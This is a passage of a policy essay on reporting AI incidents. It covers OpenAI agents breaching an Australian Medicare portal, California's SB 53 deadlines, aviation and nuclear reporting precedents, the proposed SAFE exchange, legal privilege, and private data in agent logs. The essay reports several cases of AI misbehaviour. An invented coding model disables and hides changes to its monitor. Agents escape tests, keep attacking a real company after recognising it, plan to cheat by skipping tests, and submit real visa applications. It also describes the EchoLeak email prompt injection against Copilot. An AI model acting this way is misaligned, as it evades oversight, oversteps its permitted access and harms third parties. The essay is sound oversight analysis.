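OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to send the email. Services Australia then took five days to close the portal. Faster notice could have removed nearly all of the delay between finding the breach and sending the email, but it could not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

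For those 29 days, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same way in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", so other people or agents could plausibly have repeated it. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's agents had also found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department, and such a key remains a risk until its owner learns of the exposure.

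Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. In the email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister on September 18. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Unless OpenAI meant different things by "credentials" in the two texts, the email was wrong despite the delay, and the agency was misinformed for more than two weeks about what it had lost.

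In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had notified over 100 organizations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was balancing transparency against the work of finding information in huge activity logs and was handling the most severe cases first, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. This workload can excuse part of the 54 days, but hardly the 29 days after the security team had recorded the breach.

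Kwon said the company now notifies affected organizations before it fully understands what happened, and that it had just alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He credited live monitoring of models during tests.

### Telling the victim and telling the public

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. His officials had been much less eager for OpenAI to inform the public. On September 18, a member of the minister's staff noticed OpenAI's new publication deadlines and asked whether they applied to the Medicare breach. The agency's head of information security replied that he would contact OpenAI, and later wrote that he would ask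 it not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

The officials had practical reasons to want more time. The portal had been offline for only three days, and the agency was still searching its logs and had just formed a team to deal with weaknesses in the code. An early article could have shown other attackers where to look. Services Australia had been left exposed because it was notified late, but the delay in publication gave it time to make repairs.

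A victim may also want silence to avoid embarrassment. Information Age describes staff who worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to reveal it. If victims could block publication indefinitely, other organizations with the same weakness might never learn about it. A time limit would give the victim a chance to make repairs before publication.

### From 15 days to 48 hours

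California may soon require critical AI incidents to be reported to the state much faster. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to convene experts to suggest changes to the state's AI safety laws within two months, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline remains 15 days unless the legislature changes it. Members can propose new bills from December 7, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

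For comparison, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

If a 48-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach and the clock had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 14, 27 days before it emailed Services Australia. Under a 15-day rule, it would have had until August 27. But either report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty under SB 53 to warn an agency in Australia, so victims need a separate right to be notified.

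A shorter deadline also makes it more important to define when an incident counts as discovered. OpenAI's review covers billions of agent runs, so the state could receive many false alarms if the deadline is counted from when software first flags a run as suspicious. If it is counted from when a person confirms the incident, a company can gain time by confirming it slowly.

Companies can report incidents quickly even if the reports are published later, because the deadline governs only when the government learns of an incident. The legislature wrote in SB 53, in the text published by AGORA, that timely reports were meant to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". Under the same law, the public waits for an annual summary. A company can also meet a 48-hour deadline before finishing its investigation, since the state asks for only a short statement and accepts later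 amendments.

Under the shorter deadline, the filing date would be a more precise indirect identifier, placing the discovery within two days instead of about two weeks. The Office would have to keep filing dates out of anything it passes on, including weekly or monthly counts.

### A quick warning and a later account

A two-speed system would separate the information people need immediately from the full story:

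- **Victims** hear from the developer, under its own name, as soon as it has good reason to think its model affected them. The message goes to a staffed security contact, marks uncertain facts as uncertain and is followed by corrections.
- **The government** receives a short report within 48 hours, also with the developer's name.
- **Other developers** receive a technical warning within days, without the name.
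- **The public** receives a full account months later, in the first batch after the repair or by a fixed final date.

In the invented case of the coding model that switched off its monitor, other developers might learn within a week that they should check whether their coding agents can change monitoring software. The later account would explain how the model concealed the change and what revealed it. By then, the company would have had time to fix the vulnerability, and its competitors would already have checked their own systems for it.

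The early warning is the part most likely to reveal the source to competitors. Suppose a rival considers four companies equally likely to be the source and has heard that one of them abruptly withdrew a coding agent from its own engineers that week. If the company that had the incident is five times as likely to do this as any other, the probability that this company is the source rises from 25% to 63%. Someone who read the same description in an undated batch six months later would not know which week's rumors to compare it with.

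If an incident has an outside victim, the developer may be publicly identified before the public account appears. OpenAI had to identify itself to Services Australia for its notice to be useful, and a senator's request later put the email exchange before parliament. Any other organization OpenAI has notified could also publish the notice it received. Omitting the developer's name from a later account therefore helps mainly with incidents that stayed inside the company.

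For those, whoever passes on the warning could send only the instruction to check agents' permissions, without saying that anything had happened. Competitors could infer less from this, because the advice might equally have come from a researcher or a routine test. But busy engineers might ignore it, because they would have no evidence that the danger was real.

Developers could instead accept that their peers will often guess who sent a warning, and agree not to use warnings in sales or pass them to the press. The agreement would have to hold among a handful of companies competing for the same customers, and after one breach the others would have good reason to withhold their next warning.

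## Confidentiality: a custodian that knows who reported

Rules about who may read incident reports and how they may use them can benefit a developer even if it expects its peers to recognize its incidents. Under this approach, a custodian receives the full account, including the company's name, and decides how much to pass on. Laws or contracts restrict fines, lawsuits and publicity, so a correct guess about the source does less harm.

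### How NASA handles a pilot's report

The usual model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a crash. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, D.C. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which can't punish a pilot, took over the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for the system, but it isn't allowed to ask NASA for information that could reveal who was involved in an incident, and NASA isn't allowed to share it.

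Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once clipped the corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport because another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, when in fact she or he had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have been fatal on another day, so he filed a report. A report like his goes through seven steps:

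1. The pilot sends NASA a form. A detachable strip on it carries his name and phone number. He has 10 days to file if he wants immunity.
2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report. If it describes a hazard that can't wait, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up anything the form left vague. NASA calls this the call-back.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. From then on, only the pilot can prove that he reported.
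5. The analysts remove other identifying details. The airline's name disappears, the date becomes a month and the time becomes a six-hour block.
6. NASA puts the account, including the pilot's own narrative, into a public database and reprints some accounts in a monthly bulletin.
7. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot produces the stamped strip and the FAA waives the penalty.

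The immunity in the last step is narrower than its reputation suggests. An FAA rule bars the agency from using NASA's reports to punish anyone. Under a separate policy, the FAA waives the fine or license suspension for a violation it discovered on its own, but only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has no other on record from the previous five years. Even then, the FAA may record that the pilot broke a rule. Neither the rule nor the policy covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names included.

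Some of these steps would work just as well for five companies as for hundreds of thousands of pilots:

| Step | Does it need many reporters? | What would happen with five frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending reports to a body that can't punish | No | It would work if the body also had no business with the developers |
| Call-back | No | It would work, though engineers might need weeks of follow-up |
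| Return of the strip | Partly | The custodian would need the company's name to take later corrections, and the text might reveal it anyway |
| De-identification | Yes | Competitors would often recognize the company |
| Publishing the narrative | Yes | The custodian would have to write up the lesson itself and leave out much of the story |
| Limited immunity | No | It would work, but lawmakers would find it harder to defend |

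NASA removed the make and model of the aircraft from reports until 1995, according to the FAA, and has since left them in. Knowing that a reporter flew a Boeing 737 does little to identify him, because US airlines operate well over a thousand of them. The equivalent detail in an AI report would be the name of the model, which identifies the developer.

A custodian for AI would also need the power to investigate reports and check their accuracy, which NASA doesn't have. Apart from urgent alerts, nobody checks the reports NASA receives, and the FAA warns against using them to measure trends because pilots report only some of what happens. Aviation can manage without these checks because radar, flight recorders and accident investigators supply independent evidence, but AI has much less of it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI, notes that OpenAI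 notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. An official who reads only what a developer sends could easily miss, for example, that an agent had kept running for two hours after software flagged its escape.

### The railroad version

The confidential reporting system for American railroads kept most of NASA's steps and kept NASA as the custodian, but few railroads joined. Wei and Heim put the number at 23 of about 800, a figure that comes from a 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

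A pilot can use the original system without anyone's permission, but a railroad worker can use the railroad version only if his employer has signed an agreement with the unions and the regulator. In that agreement, the railroad promises not to discipline him over a qualifying report. NASA removes the names from the report and sends it back to a small team of managers, union representatives and officials for that railroad. The team may well recognize a two-person crew on a particular line, so the worker is protected mainly by the railroad's promise.

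The large freight railroads found that promise hard to make. After a Norfolk Southern train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all seven said they would join, but they then argued with the unions for months over whether they could discipline workers who repeatedly reported mistakes. Norfolk Southern was the first to take part, starting a trial for about 1,000 employees in January 2024.

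A scheme for AI engineers would face the same obstacle. A safety researcher on a five-person team can't rely on de-identification any more than a train crew can, so her employer has to give up something before she can report safely. Freight railroads needed a national scandal before they would do that, so few AI developers are likely to do it voluntarily.

### Compulsory reports in European aviation

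Under European Union Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff must report listed kinds of incidents within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the national aviation authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority a first analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months. A voluntary channel covers incidents that aren't on the list.

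Under the regulation, "disidentified" information has had personal data such as names and addresses removed. "Anonymized" information also omits the names of the organizations involved and any other detail that would let a reader infer who reported. National databases are not allowed to contain personal details, but an airline's name isn't a personal detail, so the authority keeps it. Airlines and other bodies with a role in safety can request information from a shared European repository, but may use it only to improve safety.

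Governments may not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because somebody reported it, though national criminal law can override this. Employers may not punish the reporter either. Both protections lapse if the person acted willfully or showed severe disregard for an obvious risk.

This arrangement seems to get around Wei and Heim's finding that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. It requires the company to report and gives most of the protection to the individual. A state could copy this for AI fairly easily by requiring the developer to file under its own name and forbidding anyone to punish the engineer who found the problem. But that would do little for the developer, whose lawyers would still worry about competitors, prosecutors and plaintiffs.

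### Nuclear operators

American nuclear operators are in a position closer to that of AI developers. Roughly two dozen companies run the country's 90-odd power reactors, and everybody in the industry knows the other companies' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another and share what went wrong.

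INPO's teams, which include experts on loan from other operators, examine and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives hear the grades at a closed meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly isn't anonymous to his peers, but the public doesn't see the grade. The industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Operators also send INPO accounts of equipment failures and human errors, and INPO distributes the lessons to its members.

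At least three conditions help sustain this arrangement. Operators believe a serious accident at any plant could shut down all of them. They mostly sell electricity in different regions, so one company gains little from another's embarrassment. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, separately requires operators to report significant events. Those reports are public and name the plant, so INPO keeps its grades and candid analysis secret, but anyone can find out that the event took place.

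Frontier developers partly meet the first condition, since one company's incident can bring new laws for all of them. They don't meet the other two, because they sell similar products to the same customers and no American agency inspects frontier models with anything like the commission's powers.

INPO's secrecy has survived a court challenge. In 1984, a public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the commission for reports that INPO had given it on the condition that they stay private. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could refuse, because INPO had provided the reports voluntarily and did not customarily release such material. The Supreme Court adopted a broader version of this reasoning in 2019. A developer that gives a federal agency a confidential incident report could probably rely on the same reasoning. But a company that regularly publishes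 similar incidents, as OpenAI has begun to do, might find it harder to argue that it customarily keeps them private.

### A proposed exchange for AI incidents

In July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face, a group of technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). On August 4, its members published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters and gives NASA's system as an example to follow.

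Members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's computers without permission, obtains confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorized. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes a rule that seems written with the summer's escapes in mind: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company whose model mistook a real network for a simulation would still have to report the incident.

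The draft sets this schedule, according to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

- Affected organizations hear from the member as soon as possible.
- Customers hear within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- SAFE receives a confidential report within four business days.
- The member publishes a preliminary report within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".
- An update on repairs follows within 90 days.

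These deadlines resemble those of European aviation, but the 30-day report makes SAFE less confidential than it first appears. Once a member publishes an account under its own name, its competitors can match that account to anything SAFE distributes. For serious incidents, the company would mostly gain a few weeks of privacy. Near misses, and cases where the company's lawyers find a reason not to publish, could stay private for longer.

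The schedule would have made a large difference in the Medicare case. If it had applied to OpenAI from August 12, when its security team recorded the breach, SAFE would have received a report by August 18. The public account would have been due on September 11, one day after OpenAI emailed the agency it had broken into.

SAFE is less like NASA's aviation reporting system than its promoters suggest. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the program is modeled on NASA's, and compared the software that runs an AI agent and records its actions to a flight recorder. SAFE's members would have to preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other records from an incident, whereas NASA's system relies on written reports and doesn't use recorder data to investigate them.

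Airlines analyze recorder data from ordinary flights in a separate program, Flight Operational Quality Assurance. An FAA rule bars the agency from using data from an approved program to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This program is a closer precedent for handing over agent logs, and it includes a legal protection for the company that SAFE can't provide by itself.

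SAFE is still a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, was inviting comments on the draft and offered no way to file a report. The Linux Foundation, which now runs the alliance, had described the draft as a starting point for discussion.

The alliance has more than 100 members, but in October they did not include Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that several big companies hadn't signed and that the foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He didn't say whether OpenAI had applied.

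A broad membership helps with anonymity. If any of 100 members could have filed a report, a reader starts with 6.6 bits of uncertainty, compared with 2.3 bits for five frontier developers. A report about an office agent that deleted a customer's files could have come from almost any member, but one about a model that escaped during training would still point to the few members that train such models. As long as the biggest developers stay outside, SAFE will hear about their incidents mainly from victims.

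### Doubts about SAFE's independence

Accascina supports the idea of SAFE but thinks the draft leaves out what made him willing to report to NASA. NASA is a public agency that has no enforcement power and sells nothing to airlines. SAFE is built around the participating companies, with governments as "non-controlling observers", and he found no international public institution in the draft.

The Linux Foundation says the proposal recommends neutral operation, so that no single vendor or industry segment controls the findings. That would stop a company such as Nvidia from suppressing a report about its own software, but it might not stop the members from agreeing on a definition of an incident that suits all of them.

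Accascina proposes a fairly modest remedy in which public institutions would help define the categories and distribute de-identified lessons, but wouldn't see confidential reports or veto decisions. He names the OECD and several United Nations bodies as candidates. He also wants lessons to be public by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but wouldn't decide alone whether publication was safe.

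His rule would benefit small developers and users outside the alliance, who can make the same mistakes as its members. For a frontier developer, it brings back the problem that a public lesson detailed enough to act on may identify the company.

SAFE also offers no protection from fines or lawsuits. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned newsletter item, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs a member had preserved for everyone's benefit.

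Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Companies already exchange cybersecurity warnings, but these usually concern a criminal who attacked them. A SAFE report could describe how a company's own product attacked somebody else, and no member had filed such a report when Soriano spoke.

### Sharing among competitors

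The leading developers already have an information exchange. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, worrying capabilities, and threats such as attempts at unauthorized access. In its slides, the Forum defines vulnerabilities as exploitable flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions, and gives jailbreaks as an example.

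This arrangement is almost the reverse of NASA's system, because all the recipients are competitors. With six members, a company that received an unsigned warning would have only five possible sources to consider. Members have to trust one another to use what they learn for safety and keep it out of sales pitches. Each can also punish a breach by sharing less the next time, which works better among six companies than among 600.

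In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It also distinguished this ongoing, two-way sharing from incident reporting, in which an event triggers a formal notice to a government body. The agreement mostly concerns what Wei and Heim call issues, such as a new way to jailbreak a model. A company can warn its peers about a jailbreak without admitting that its model has done any harm.

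An agreement to share also can't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic didn't know that its models had broken out of tests until it reviewed them after the Hugging Face attack, so it couldn't have told the other members before then.

### Legal protections and their gaps

California's exemption from public-records requests is the easiest protection to provide, but it covers the least. It applies only to the state's copy of a report, so an opponent in a lawsuit can ask a court to order the company to produce its own copy. The exemption also may not prevent officials from using the information themselves. Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint, for example, made public how often OpenAI had told the state it had lost control of its agents.

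A promise of confidentiality from a private body such as SAFE is weaker still. Researchers working with Boston College promised former members of the Irish Republican Army that their interviews would stay secret until the interviewees died. In 2011, American prosecutors subpoenaed the tapes on behalf of British police, and courts ordered the college to hand over some of them. A contract among SAFE's members wouldn't protect their reports from a court order any better.

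A report stays out of court only if the law makes it privileged, meaning that nobody can demand it or use it as evidence. American hospitals have had such a privilege since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a federally listed patient safety organization, and a patient who sues can't obtain that analysis. She can still get her medical records and question the staff. A criminal court can obtain the analysis if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

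The supreme courts of Kentucky, in 2014, and Florida, in 2017, held that the hospital privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to produce. A hospital couldn't make such a report secret by also sending it to a safety organization.

If a similar privilege covered AI and courts read it the same way, it would not protect a report filed under SB 53, but it could protect the analysis of a near miss that a developer sent voluntarily to a custodian. In the invented case of the coding model that switched off its monitor, a plaintiff could obtain the log showing that the model did so, but not the engineers' frank discussion of why nobody had stopped it. She might need an expensive expert to work out what the engineers had already explained to the custodian.

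A third kind of protection limits how regulators can use a report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives all three kinds to companies that report cyberattacks to the federal government. It exempts their reports from public-records laws, keeps the reports and their drafts out of evidence, and generally bars federal, state and local authorities from regulating or punishing a company based on information obtained solely through its report.

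Lawmakers could copy these provisions for AI, but the word "solely" would still let authorities act on a second source, such as a call from Hugging Face. Such protection is therefore strongest for near misses that nobody else knows about.

The White House has proposed a looser version. On November 12, officials of President Trump's AI task force asked federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a Shorouk News article relaying Bloomberg's account, says the officials worried that older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers to report incidents or face unspecified consequences.

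The request is known from an unnamed official's account of a closed meeting. It was addressed to agencies and is not a law, and it can't bind the states or private plaintiffs. Bonta sued OpenAI four days later.

It is also unclear who would hold the federal reports. The task force has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael may still choose a neutral custodian. If he doesn't, developers will be in much the same position as pilots in 1975, when the agency asking them to report their mistakes could also punish them.

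The government may even be the victim. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website between May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government. A custodian's promise to hide the company's name from the victim would have made no sense in that case, though a promise about penalties might have.

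### Should companies get immunity?

A reader named Justin Philip Flores raised the political objection in a comment under Accascina's article. He wrote that pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the same after weeks of news about escaped models. He added that air traffic controllers can see what an airplane does without anyone reporting it, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to tell it. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record "rather than no system at all".

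Waiving a penalty also matters more to a pilot than to a large AI company. A pilot can't work while the FAA has suspended his license. SB 53's highest fine is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, so waiving it would give the company little reason to report anything. The company has more to fear from large lawsuits, but immunity from those would deny compensation to injured people, who had no say in the bargain. It would also weaken the accountability that is the main reason for naming companies.

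Aviation does offer companies some immunity, however. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for employees, and airlines have one of their own. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately, and carries out a repair plan that the FAA accepts and supervises.

That supervision failed badly in March 2007. Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 airplanes without required inspections for fuselage cracks. An FAA inspector accepted the disclosure, and the airline kept carrying passengers in some of those airplanes for several days. It had used the program to get the benefit of disclosure without first stopping the violation. After other inspectors complained, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

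A similar program for AI would need inspectors who could tell whether a developer had fixed its monitoring, and who were independent enough of the company to check. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but reviewing a short statement takes much less work than inspecting a repair.

Lawmakers could reduce the downsides of immunity by limiting it to near misses, where there is nobody to compensate. A developer would qualify only if it reported the event promptly and completely, before any outsider found it, and would lose the protection if it had hidden anything. A regulator would give up very little, since it would probably never have learned of most of these events otherwise. But once a near miss is on file, the company can no longer claim ignorance if the same fault later injures someone. For that reason alone, its lawyers might advise against reporting,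 even with immunity for the near miss.

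## User conversations and agent logs inside reports

Immunity and secrecy rules can protect a company that reports an incident, but the records behind its report may also contain private information about people who had no part in that arrangement. If a user asks an AI agent to sort her email, the agent's log can include messages from everyone who wrote to her. California's short statement doesn't require such records, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent misbehaved will usually ask for the log.

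### Why investigators ask for the log

In 2025, security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and called it EchoLeak. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal the recipient's confidential data, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the public notices about EchoLeak describe what happened but not why Copilot followed the commands hidden in an email. It may have mistaken them for the user's own, or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft would probably need a different fix in each case. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the prompts that followed, and the reasoning text the model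 wrote while working out what to do.

The log can also show whether the agent was at fault. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in how the developer built the system, in the circumstances (such as a malicious web page or a broken tool) and in how the agent handled the task. An agent that doesn't respond to an error message may have overlooked it, or the software around the model may have failed to pass it on.

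Reasoning text can be revealing. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent wrote down its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues caution that such text doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at its actions, so an investigator has to compare it with what the agent did.

Pustozerova and colleagues list the records that a report on an attacked agent should draw on, and think that their description of the agent could also serve for accidents such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Five kinds of record on their list are especially likely to contain information about people:

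| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Whose information it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between user and agent | What the user actually asked for | The user and anyone she mentions |
| Reasoning text | How the agent interpreted the request | The same people, plus the model's guesses about them |
| Memory | Whether something stored earlier misled the agent | People from earlier, unrelated tasks |
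| Data read and written | What the agent saw and what it changed | Strangers whose files it opened |
| Tool calls | Which programs it used, with what settings and results | Account holders, recipients of messages |

The list also includes authentication tokens, which give an agent access to an account. They help an investigator trace whose permissions the agent was using. But anyone who reads the report could use a token that still works to get into the same account, so the developer should cancel it before sharing the log.

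The log often no longer exists by the time someone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so a company that deleted logs after 30 days would have erased the log of a similar incident before anyone looked for it.

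Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has access to a user's accounts or helps with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. That would help investigators, but developers would then keep some of the most sensitive logs the longest.

### Strangers in the log

Users at least chose to type something into the system, but many of the other people who appear in an agent log have never heard of the agent.

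During a security test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain happened to match its fictional target's. According to AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*, which lists incidents by developer, the model reportedly took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of data from a live system. Across four runs, it continued the attack after recognizing that the target was probably real.

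If the database returned those rows to the model, the log of the test contains a copy of them. If the rows described the company's customers, Anthropic now holds information about people who may have no connection with Anthropic. An investigator needs to know what was in the rows to measure the harm. To find out why the model carried on, she needs its reasoning text and commands, but probably not the rows.

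The AI Incident Database has other cases that involve people other than the user. An assistant called Instinct reportedly summarized a company founder's emails after the founder had disconnected it from the account, so its records may include the words of everyone who wrote them. Meta's Muse agent reportedly disclosed a seller's home address in Toronto and arranged for someone to turn up there unexpectedly. In a third case, an agent exploited flaws in an application, changed people's personal data and opened invoices.

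Reasoning text can add information that nobody provided. A model that reads a few emails about doctors' appointments might write that the user is probably pregnant. The guess may be wrong, but anyone who reads the log can still link it to her.

A developer can ask a user for permission to share a conversation, but asking several hundred people in somebody else's database is harder. The developer may not know how to reach them and would have to read more of their data to find out.

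### Recognizing people without their names

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether ordinary language models with web search could still identify some of the interviewees.

Li looked at the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned at least one publication. For six of those 24, the models found the work the scientist was talking about, and Li confirmed each match by comparing methods, results, timelines and the makeup of the research team. Some of the works were theses or dissertations, which have a single author, so the match identified the interviewee. A match with a joint paper narrows the possible interviewees to its co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes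 and cost less than 50 cents.

The six interviews Li matched are 25% of those that mentioned a publication but only 5% of all the interviews with scientists. Li also had no list of the interviewees' real names to check the matches against. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed accounts of their work, and the interviewer began by asking each of them to describe a recent project. A request to a chatbot for a recipe contains much less information to search for.

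The number of identifiable scientists could grow, though. In a seventh interview, the model was as confident as in the other six, but the project still seemed to be under peer review. The search had already found earlier papers that shared many authors. Once the new paper comes out, anyone who kept a copy of the interview can try again to identify the scientist.

Li told Anthropic about the results a day after the interviews appeared, and suggested at least hiding the interviews temporarily and asking the participants again for consent. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By January 8, 2026, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description but taken no further action.

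A developer that shares an incident log can't give the same answer, because the people in the log never agreed to an interview. They also had no reason to be careful about what they wrote. Even the scientists, who knew they were being interviewed, criticized colleagues and admitted doubts about their own skills.

In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published a larger study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their agents identified participants from the same Anthropic interviews and users of the discussion site Hacker News. In tests where the researchers knew the right answers, their methods found up to 68% of the true matches with 90% of the proposed matches correct, while older methods found almost none. Those tests used people's online profiles and posts, which usually contain more material than a single conversation.

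The model's words in a chat log can identify the user. Li cites a 2024 study by Brigham and colleagues that linked ChatGPT conversations to published news articles containing machine-generated text. If a journalist publishes an article that a chatbot drafted for her, someone who reads the conversation can search for the chatbot's sentences and find her byline, even if her name has been deleted from the conversation.

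### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court in New York has had to decide how much of users' conversations other people may read once the names are removed. The case combines 16 lawsuits by newspapers and authors, including the *New York Times*. The news organizations wanted their experts to study how ChatGPT used news articles and how often it attributed invented text to the *Times*, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve user logs, although the company objected that this was disproportionate and conflicted with its retention policies.

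*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the news organizations first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the conversations that involved those works. Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

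OpenAI had argued that handing over unrelated conversations would needlessly invade users' privacy. It also objected that each log was an entire conversation, not a single question and answer. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* (2026), an article on a French site for software developers, the company compared this to listening to a whole private discussion instead of a five-second snippet.

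Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought three safeguards protected those interests well enough. The plaintiffs would get only a small sample of the logs, OpenAI would remove personally identifying information from it, and an existing court order restricted what anyone could do with evidence in the case. Stein also found that ChatGPT users differed from people on a wiretapped phone line because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

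That last argument applies poorly to agent logs. Customers whose records are in a hacked database didn't submit anything to the developer, and neither did a friend whose illness a user describes to a chatbot.

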